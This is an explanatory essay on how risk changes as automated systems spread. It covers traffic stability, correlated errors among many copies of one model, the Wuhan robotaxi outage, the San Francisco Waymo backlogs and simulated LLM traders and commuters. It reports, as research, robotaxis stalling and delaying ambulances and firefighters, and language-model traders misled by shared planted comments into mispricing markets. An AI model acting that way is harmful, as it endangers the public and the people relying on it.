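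The disturbances that grew were also very slow, taking about a minute or more to complete one cycle at 10 metres per second and more than nine minutes at 20. Gunter and colleagues did their two-car tests at moderate speeds on a ten-mile road, which takes about 12 minutes to drive at 50 mph. A car could pass tests like these and still amplify slow disturbances in a long line, although the seven ACC models failed the tests.

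### One controlled car on a ring and 100 on a freeway

Automated cars can also calm traffic when they are rare, if they are designed to. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this on a circular track in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. According to the review *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the test used 22 cars, only one of which could control its speed automatically. At first people drove all the cars, and a stop-and-go wave formed. After about 90 seconds the wave was steady, with every car repeatedly speeding up and braking. Then the automated car switched to automatic speed control, with a person still steering, and the wave soon disappeared. The automatic control also improved fuel economy and reduced hard braking.

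One car in 22 is 4.5 percent of the traffic, far below the critical share of 32 percent in the example. This car damped disturbances much more strongly than a car with a slightly better gain would. If each of the 21 human drivers had a gain of 1.05, together they would multiply a disturbance by about 2.8 on each trip around the ring, so the automated car would have to remove nearly two thirds of it each time to keep it from growing. A ring makes this easier to test because the same wave keeps returning to the same car and nobody can overtake.

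The CIRCLES consortium, a group of mostly US universities, tested the idea in November 2022 by running 100 specially equipped cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 roadside cameras recorded every vehicle along about four miles. Software combined commercial traffic data with reports from the cars to choose a target speed for each stretch of road. On 97 of the cars, an onboard computer followed these targets by adjusting the car's ordinary cruise control. The consortium's project report, *CIRCLES*, puts their share of local traffic at more than 2 percent.

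At a 2 percent share, about 49 human drivers follow each controlled car. If each driver amplified a disturbance by 5 percent (a gain of 1.05), it would be about 11 times larger when it reached the next controlled car, which would have to remove more than 90 percent of it to restore its original size. Drivers can also change lanes to fill any large gap that a controlled car leaves. Controlled cars are therefore much less certain to damp disturbances on a freeway than on a ring.

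The most direct published result from the test comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which reports that a single vehicle, driving differently in one of the four lanes, made speeds steadier over time and more similar between vehicles. The journal version, published in 2025, specifies that this was during rush hour. It is encouraging that one car could have a measurable effect on a real freeway, but the result doesn't show how many crashes a full fleet would prevent or how much fuel it would save.

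The ring and freeway tests used cars meant to smooth traffic, whereas the ACC systems that Gunter and colleagues tested were ordinary products. Whether more automation makes traffic calmer therefore depends on which kind people buy. Multiplying the benefit at a 2 percent share by 50 also doesn't predict the effect at saturation, because once a few cars have removed most of a wave, additional cars have less to remove.

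### Simulations from 0 to 100 percent

No city has fully automated traffic, so evidence about safety at high shares of automated vehicles comes mainly from simulations. Their results differ on how safety changes as the share rises, and even on whether automation improves it.

In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025), the rate of safety violations on a two-lane roundabout rose and then fell as the automated share of vehicles increased from 20 percent. The rate peaked at 3.7 percent at a share of about 43 percent, was around 3.2 percent at slightly higher shares, and fell to 0.9 percent when at least two thirds of the vehicles were automated. A city that stopped increasing the share at 40 percent because of the early trend would have stopped when the violation rate was near its highest.

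*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* found a different pattern for safety. Compared with no automation, safety violations were 9.3 percent lower when 20 percent of vehicles were automated and 13 percent lower at 40 percent. Delays, however, rose gradually once the share passed 20 percent, and with full automation they were about as long as with none.

Other gains come mostly at high deployment shares. In a simulation in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), automated vehicles trained by trial and error raised road capacity by 1.1 percent at a 50 percent share, 2.3 percent at 75 percent, and 7.5 percent at 100 percent. About 70 percent of the total gain came from automating the last quarter of the vehicles. The simulation measured capacity, not safety, but the pattern of gains resembles the earlier result for vehicles that share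 sensor data by radio.

Lyu and colleagues found in a simulation that the effect of automation on traffic flow depends on speed. At 10 metres per second, automated cars left longer gaps than human drivers, so a road full of them carried fewer vehicles. At 20 and 30 metres per second, they left shorter gaps, so the road could carry more. But when traffic became dense enough to slow down, flow fell more sharply at high automated shares, and fully automated traffic had the lowest flow in congestion. The simulation has only one lane, so it leaves out merging and any congestion that automated cars cause by choosing the same routes.

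### Why the simulations disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the gaps that researchers assume. The 7.5 percent gain in capacity in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* amounts to vehicles passing a given point every 2.10 seconds instead of every 2.26. A driver can change the time gap by much more than that 0.16 seconds by pressing a button. In Gunter and colleagues' fitted values, the ACC of the car used in the eight-car test had a target time gap of 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting and 2.1 seconds at its longest. Assuming that owners prefer the longer setting could turn a simulated gain into a loss.

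Shorter gaps let a road carry more vehicles, but in the ACC rule they make disturbances grow faster. Lyu and colleagues suggest improving how automated cars respond to speed changes instead of lengthening their gaps, because a better response could smooth traffic without reducing capacity. In the ACC rule, this corresponds to raising k<sub>2</sub>.

In the roundabout simulation, how the automated cars made decisions mattered at least as much as how many of them there were. When half the vehicles were automated, two alternative methods of choosing manoeuvres led to collision rates of 33 and 29 percent. Both methods came from game theory, which models each driver as choosing the best response to the others. The study's own method did far better at the same share. Collision rates as high as 33 and 29 percent are better evidence about the two methods than about any vehicle a company would put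 on the road.

Lyu and colleagues note that simulations in which automated vehicles communicate with each other often report better capacity or stability. Studies of commercial vehicles, which mostly don't communicate, have found cautious gaps, delayed responses and string instability. The need for communication also helps explain why some benefits appear only at high deployment shares. If five cars in a row must all be connected to coordinate, random mixing produces such a group only 3 percent of the time at a 50 percent share, compared with 59 percent of the time at a 90 percent share.

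The level of automation can also reverse the result. In *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, dangerous situations became more common as partly automated cars spread. On the simulated roundabout, where no one had to take over, violations were rarest at high deployment shares. A handover is most likely when conditions are already difficult, as happened at the end of Gunter and colleagues' line of vehicles. Evidence about vehicles that need a human to take over is therefore a poor guide to vehicles that don't, and vice versa.

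Collision risk also depends on the road itself. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a network in which robot vehicles coordinated traffic at junctions without signals. Collision rates were generally lower with more of these junctions, less traffic, and left turns converted into straight-through movements. A risk curve from one junction may therefore not apply to another on the same street.

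### Near misses in place of crashes

Crashes are rare, and many driving models are designed to produce almost none, so researchers often count near misses instead. One common measure is time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car is 20 metres behind another and approaching at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is four seconds. Another is post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. The roundabout study used this measure alongside its violation rates. A third is the time gap between two vehicles, which is considered risky below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

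Near-miss counts can mislead when the mix of human and automated drivers changes. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, which is a time gap of one second, and the first brakes hard. The near-miss count is the same whether the second car is automated or driven by a human, but the outcome can differ. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before starting to brake, so if both cars brake equally hard to a stop, they collide. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds covers only six metres before braking and stops safely.

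A simulation in which automated cars follow closely can thus show more conflicts as their share rises, even if crashes would become rarer. But a researcher who assumes fast reactions and treats short gaps as safe could also miss a real danger, because some automated systems don't react much faster than an attentive person. The delays that Gunter and colleagues fitted to ACC systems ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds.

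Near-miss measures are probably most useful for comparing the same kind of vehicle in the same kind of encounter at different deployment shares. They are least useful when totaled across shares, because the total combines encounters between human drivers, encounters between automated cars, and mixed encounters. It would be better to report each kind of encounter separately, along with how hard the vehicles braked and how quickly they reacted.

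### How people adapt

Most of these simulations keep human behaviour fixed while the automated share rises, but real drivers may copy what they see. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* reviews earlier simulator experiments in which people left shorter gaps after driving beside platoons of closely spaced automated vehicles. In another experiment, people's gaps shrank as the share of automated vehicles rose.

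If people copied short gaps on real roads, the critical share of automated cars, at which traffic becomes stable, would change. In the first example, it was 32 percent. If shorter gaps raised G<sub>human</sub> from 1.05 to 1.08, it would be 42 percent. Someone who measured human drivers before automated cars arrived would then predict stability at too low a share.

The truck experiment found no such copying. As the share of automated trucks rose from 20 to 80 percent, the share of following time that people spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 percent. But this was because the share they spent behind trucks, where they kept longer gaps, rose from 8 to 48 percent.

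This reassuring result may not carry over to real roads. The same paper cites studies of real driving in which people followed trucks more closely than cars, perhaps because they couldn't see the traffic ahead. If that is typical, more trucks would mean more time at short gaps. The experiment also used a virtual-reality headset, in which people tend to underestimate distances. Each drive lasted about eight minutes, long enough to show an immediate reaction but not a habit that takes months to form.

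Pedestrians could adapt as well, if they learn that automated cars always yield. Suppose one human driver in 200 would fail to stop for somebody who steps into the road, and every automated car would stop. Suppose also that pedestrians can't tell the cars apart, and step out only if the chance that the next car won't stop is below one in 1,000. In this simple model, nobody steps out until the automated share passes 80 percent, and then everybody does. The risk per crossing jumps from zero to nearly one in 1,000, then falls back to zero as automated cars replace the remaining human drivers.

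Pedestrians who can recognise automated cars, as most people can with a Waymo, could step out in front of them at any deployment share and still wait for human drivers. This behaviour would then appear early, as soon as people had enough experience with the cars, and would mostly delay the passengers.

Both predictions assume that people know the odds and act in their own interest, and both deserve much less weight than measured behaviour. Parents with small children will probably not step in front of a moving car just because its software is designed to yield. A city could test the argument by filming the same crossings for several years as robotaxis become more common, and recording how often people step out in front of each kind of car. It could also film the traffic behind, since each sudden stop for a pedestrian starts a disturbance that the following cars will either damp or amplify.

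## Many copies of one system making the same mistake

Copies of one system can make the same mistake at the same time, even if they never interact. This tendency is called correlated error. Two human drivers on opposite sides of a city rarely make the same mistake at the same moment, but two robotaxis run the same software and may depend on the same servers. A weak correlation hardly matters among ten copies, but among 10,000 it can account for most of the variation in the total number of mistakes.

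### How correlation limits the benefit of numbers

Suppose each of N systems makes an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two systems have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always match. The variance of the total error is the sum of N individual variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

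[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As systems are added, the part divided by N shrinks because independent errors cancel out, but the other part, ρσ², stays the same.

The average of n independent systems would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the formula above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent systems:

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

This number can never exceed 1/ρ. The table shows it for several correlations.

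| Number of systems | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 | 2.5 |

When the correlation ρ between the systems' errors is 0.01, ten systems act like about 9 independent ones, but 10,000 act like only about 99. In a trial of ten systems, this correlation raises the variance of the average error by 9 percent. Detecting that increase would take roughly 1,000 days of data, even if the daily errors followed a bell curve. With 10,000 systems, the variance is about 100 times what it would be if their errors were independent, which would be noticeable within weeks.

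If each car in a fleet of 10,000 breaks down on 1 percent of days, and the breakdowns are independent, the fleet will have about 100 a day, usually give or take 10. If the breakdowns of any two cars have a correlation of 0.01, the typical variation is about 100 instead of 10. This could happen if no cars break down on half of all days and 2 percent break down on the other half. It could also happen if the whole fleet breaks down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and the cars are independent the rest of the time. The average and the correlation are nearly the same either way, but the worst day has about 200 breakdowns in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

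The effect of correlated errors also depends on deployment share. Suppose some of 10,000 drivers are human and the rest are AI systems. The human drivers' errors are independent, while the errors of any two AI drivers have a correlation of 0.01. The number of pairs of AI drivers grows with roughly the square of the AI share, so shared errors add only about 1 percent to the variance of the average error at a 1 percent share but multiply it by about 100 at saturation.

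A company can estimate ρ before saturation by giving many copies the same inputs in a laboratory, or by pooling data from many sites. Laboratory tests will miss some causes of correlated failure, though, such as a server that every copy depends on in the field.

### The Wuhan outage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that robotaxis were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police said more than 100 of them had stopped because of a "system malfunction", according to Newsday, which mentioned no injuries. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck for 90 minutes and that WIRED had found at least three accidents.

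The cause is still uncertain. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed a rule to stop where they were. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that one passenger said customer service had blamed a network fault, but that Apollo Go had still not published the cause by September, after the service had partly resumed.

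If the network explanation is right, it was fairly sensible for each car to stop. One robotaxi that loses its connection and stops on a quiet street is a minor nuisance, but 100 stopping at once on a city's main roads cause traffic jams and rear-end crashes. The whole evening would add a few collisions without injuries to a crash rate per mile. The Waymos that stalled in San Francisco's power cut the previous December would also barely affect that rate.

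Apollo Go's cars were presumably a small share of Wuhan's traffic, so most traffic could still get around them. If nearly every vehicle had depended on the same platform and followed the same rule, few would have kept moving, and ambulances would have had trouble getting through.

China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months after the outage and resumed issuing them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). According to 凤凰网, a draft national standard completed in June would require automated cars to handle a lost connection safely without remote help. The standard should prevent a repeat of this failure, but a shared software bug could still stop every car. Dividing a city among operators with separate software and servers would limit how many cars either problem could stop.

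### Whether different language models make different mistakes

Using models from several companies protects against an outage at one of them, but the models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

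In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

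As in the fleet example, the average correlation can hide how often everything fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on 5.2 percent of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from pairwise correlations. This estimate rests on only 17 problems, and the plausible range for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.4, but even the low end would make a unanimous answer less reassuring than the correlations suggest.

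Different models still make less correlated errors than copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Across four sets of results, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. By the formula, unlimited copies of one model would be equivalent to at most 1.4 independent systems, and a large mixture of models to at most about 2.7.

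Even when diversity reduces correlation, it may not prevent many shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)]

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. They tested 15 models, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but reduced the rate of shared mistakes only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, shared mistakes were slightly more common across families.

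The formula helps to explain why. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate instead would cut it to 4.2 percent. More accurate models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes and still make fewer shared mistakes.

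### Comparing models with people

Human errors are correlated too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. When many managers share a prejudice, the resulting errors don't cancel out. The fair comparison is therefore between two groups that each have correlated errors, and the available evidence suggests that people are more diverse than models.

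In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so people and models may not have faced equally difficult questions. Kohli compared people and models on the same questions and estimated that ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, while answers from nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5.

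Kohli's comparison probably favors people, because the correct answer to each question was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen. If most of them made the same mistake, it counted as the right answer, and a model that avoided it was marked wrong. The gap is large enough that people may well be more diverse than models anyway, but I would not put much weight on its exact size.

A mixture of people and models could be more reliable than either group alone. Suppose that people and models are equally accurate on average, that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, that any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, and that people's errors are unrelated to models' errors. A large crowd of people is then as reliable as 5 independent forecasters. Replacing a fifth of them with models raises this to 6.3, but replacing everyone lowers it to 1.3. A trial at a low deployment share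 would therefore show an improvement, even though saturation would leave the group less reliable than it was without models.

Accuracy can make up for the lost diversity. The error that remains in a large group is ρσ², so a low σ² can offset a high ρ. If the models' typical error were half the size of a person's, their variance would be a quarter as large, and a crowd of only models would be about as reliable as the crowd of people. If the models were more accurate than that, saturation would improve reliability.

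### When agreement helps a market and when it harms one

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how correlated behaviour affects a market. They first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and subtracted the part of its trading that the price gap explained. They measured how strongly the remaining behaviour correlated across the 21 pairs of models.

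The correlation between two models rose with their average general capability, on both a test of knowledge and reasoning and a ranking based on people's votes. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging even an unlimited number of such models would leave a variance of 0.010, which is about half of a single model's 0.021 and about what averaging two independent models would leave.

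These 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them. The remaining behaviour also isn't all error. Two capable models might both react sensibly to the same analyst's opinion, which would raise their correlation without making either wrong.

Next, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through, then fell to 90 about two thirds of the way through. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. Net buying pushed the price up and net selling pushed it down. The researchers varied the model's share of traders from 0 to 100 percent and measured the average distance between the price and the true value.

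When the models had sound information, this pricing error fell steadily for all three as their share rose, reaching between about 1.3 and 2.1 at saturation. The model that traded most aggressively on price gaps had the smallest error. Because the copies agreed with each other and were right, they moved the price to the true value faster.

In another experiment, every trader using a language model read the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. Pricing error now rose with the models' share, and at saturation it was five to seven times what random traders alone produced. When the true value jumped to 120 while the price was still near 100, a model that corrected for the claimed error would have estimated the value at about 92 to 96 and sold when it should have bought. Every order the models placed moved the price in the right direction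 when the comments were neutral, but only 42 to 68 percent did when the comments were misleading.

Agreement among the models therefore helped when their information was sound and did harm when it was bad. In a trial with sound information, prices would have kept improving as the share of language models rose to saturation. To find the problem, a tester would also have had to give all the models the same bad information.

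The simulations are small, with five runs per condition in the first experiment and three in the second. Real markets have many assets, and their human traders do research instead of trading at random. The misleading comments also told the models how to adjust their estimates, which is a severe test. The researchers didn't give each copy different misleading comments, so the experiment can't separate the harm of being misled from the extra harm of all copies being misled in the same way. The formula predicts that independent mistakes in both directions would largely cancel out.

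### Algorithmic monoculture

A shared algorithm can also make outcomes worse without any bad information or outage. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

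Suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre. A recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent, and last 20 percent. The algorithm ranks her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent, and last 20 percent. These invented numbers give each firm the following chances of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
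|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

Each firm gets better results with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. But each then has a 40 percent chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 41.25 percent if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 82.5 to 80 percent. When the algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas with separate recruiters, one might have chosen her even if the other overlooked her.

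A pilot at one firm would have correctly found that the algorithm raised that firm's chance from 41.25 to 47.5 percent. Using that result to predict what happens when both firms adopt the algorithm would have given the wrong answer.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of recruiter accuracy, if the errors in the rankings meet certain conditions. The losses in their examples were small. In one, total value fell by about 4 percent, and in another, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, both firms gain from sharing it.

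*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the harm in a more general model. If rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, firms that act in their own interest still achieve at least half of the best possible total value. Kleinberg et al. consider this reassuring, and it may be for hiring. The same guarantee would be less reassuring for a safety system, because the system could still work only half as well as possible.

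The same people may also be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since good recruiters would also agree about who can't do the job.

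Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. This is a good reply about hiring, but it doesn't apply to decisions without a quota. If two hospitals use the same program to look for tumours, a patient whose tumour it misses at one gains little from a second opinion at the other, and nobody else's tumour is found instead.

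Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm could combine the judgements of many different ones. In their simulations, this combined algorithm chose better candidates than either separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. But somebody would still have to build and maintain the separate algorithms, and firms have less reason to do that once they can buy a shared one.

They find the loss of experimentation more worrying. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs, always picking the one that had done better so far. When everyone shared the same data, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. Groups that didn't share data with each other were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify it. Similarly, if every robotaxi in a city avoids the same street because of a few bad early trips, the fleet may never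 collect the data that would show the street is safe.

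## Robotaxis and AI agents competing for limited capacity

A cautious rule can be safe when a few systems follow it and cause an overload when many do. Robotaxis, for example, can request advice from remote staff when their software is uncertain what to do. One car that requests advice before crossing a difficult junction takes up perhaps a minute of a staff member's time, and probably crosses more safely. But if a thousand cars send requests at once, the staff can't keep up, and the cars wait in the road and block other traffic, even though every car may be working as its designers intended.

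### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced the checks during its early deployment and they had worked in smaller outages, but "we are now refining them to match our current scale."

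Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were already dark at noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. A trial of the same rule during this power cut would have looked successful if it had ended at 4:30.

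The commission counts a stop when a car can't proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. Waymo recorded 1,593 of these, or about two per car. SFCTA therefore seems to have counted stops rather than cars when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

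Waymo argues that the number of stops doesn't show how much its cars affected traffic, because some were waiting in jams or behind other stopped vehicles. That objection is fair, but the count also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The average crossing went fairly well, but a few badly placed cars could do a lot of harm.

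SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026 describes some of that harm. At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, so it was harder to get help with a stopped car when the most cars were stopped. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it had for each car.

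### A queue of one-minute requests

The staffing ratio matters because a fleet can have plenty of operators on a normal day and far too few in an emergency. As an invented example, suppose a pilot fleet has 20 cars and two operators, and the company later expands to 1,000 cars and 15 operators. Requests arrive at random, and each takes one minute on average.

| | 20 cars, 2 operators | 1,000 cars, 15 operators |
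|---|---|---|
| Requests the operators can answer per hour | 120 | 900 |
| Requests per hour on a normal day (0.5 per car) | 10 | 500 |
| Average wait on a normal day | Under half a second | Under half a second |
| Requests per hour in a power cut (4 per car) | 80 | 4,000 |
| Result in a power cut | Average wait of about 25 seconds | Backlog initially grows by 3,100 an hour |

On a normal day, the average wait is slightly shorter in the large fleet, because when all 15 operators are busy, one soon becomes free. A manager who watched waiting times would have no reason to hire more operators. But the large fleet can absorb only an 80 percent rise in requests, compared with a twelvefold rise for the small fleet.

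The backlog can't grow at 3,100 an hour forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. After a quarter of an hour, nearly half of the 1,000 cars would be waiting. The queue would eventually level off at about 775 cars, and each request would take about 52 minutes.

Stopped cars can also create more requests by blocking the cars behind them. Suppose a smaller disturbance raises the rate to 0.6 requests per car per hour, or 600 an hour across the fleet, and each request leads to an average of 0.4 more from blocked cars. Those requests lead to further ones in the same way, so the total is 600/(1 − 0.4), or 1,000 an hour, which is more than the operators can handle even though they could have handled the initial 600.

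Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those from a staff shortage alone. He also raised the possibilities that the cars had lost their connection or had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the idea of a backlog but doesn't show how well the company managed it.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can also mark an area as having a power cut. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars in a regional outage no longer need to ask remote staff about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This seems much better than hiring for the worst day, which in the example would require at least 67 operators instead of 15. But if the human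 check was preventing some bad crossings, removing it will bring them back, and all the cars in the area will lose that protection at the same time.

### The Fourth of July gridlock and the November storms

Waymo's change applied only to dark traffic lights, and the next large jam had other causes. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Afterwards, with the Golden Gate Bridge closed, dozens of Waymos were stranded in the Presidio, a park next to the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that many people there also lost phone service. One passenger described a long row of Waymos without "a single normal car" among them.

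Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, told the broadcaster that a car without communications can't get help. He also said Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, so they couldn't free 100 stuck cars at once. Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars by that August. If Koopman is right, it had very roughly one assistant for every hundred cars, which is fewer per car than the large fleet in the example.

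Battery charge was also limited. Waymo confirmed that some of its cars ran out of power in the traffic and needed towing, but did not say how many (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). A car with enough charge for an ordinary evening may run out during several hours in a jam, and it then prolongs the jam for the cars behind it.

KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks and blocked it for hours. Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that cars had stopped in travel lanes and city shuttle buses were trapped in the gridlock. He also cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety workers had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

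It's hard to tell how much of the jam Waymo caused. Uber told city supervisors that a few obstructions can affect a whole network when an area has few ways in and out. It said that 66 percent of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 p.m., twice as bad as during a busy air show the previous October. But Uber competes with Waymo, and its drivers' speeds don't show who caused the jam. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wanted regulators to consider banning Waymos during major events, but even he called them only one part of a "stew of bad things." Many visitors had also come in their own cars.

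In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Five days later it paused the service again, this time before the next storms arrived and with no end date, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026).

Taking robotaxis off the road before a storm is sensible while most people have another way to travel. At saturation, the same decision would leave a city without most of its transport. Smith made a similar point after the Fourth of July, when he told ABC7 that emergency room staff still need to reach the hospital. A city that relies on withdrawing robotaxis in bad conditions would need either to limit its dependence on them or to have a fleet that can keep driving through those conditions.

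### Two roads and one warning

A company whose robotaxis share a queue of operators can see that queue, but AI agents acting for different people can overload a resource that no one is in charge of. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with a simple game in which commuters choose between two identical roads. Each road takes 20 minutes when empty, and its travel time rises linearly with its share of the commuters, reaching 100 minutes if everyone takes it.

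If x is one road's share of the travellers, the average travel time is

x(20 + 80x) + (1 − x)[20 + 80(1 − x)] = 60 + 160(x − ½)²

The average is lowest, at 60 minutes, when the roads are equally busy. A 60:40 split adds only 1.6 minutes, while a 90:10 split adds 25.6.

In the main experiment, 50 agents played for 60 rounds. Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, run without extra reasoning. It received the rules and its own recent travel times. Ezaki and colleagues compared four versions of a daily message, running the experiment ten times with each.

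With no message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth and travel time typically averaged 96 minutes. Reporting both roads' travel times from the previous day reduced the average to 71 minutes, and naming the less crowded road reduced it to 64. Adding a warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road, so it might become congested, raised the average to 95 minutes.

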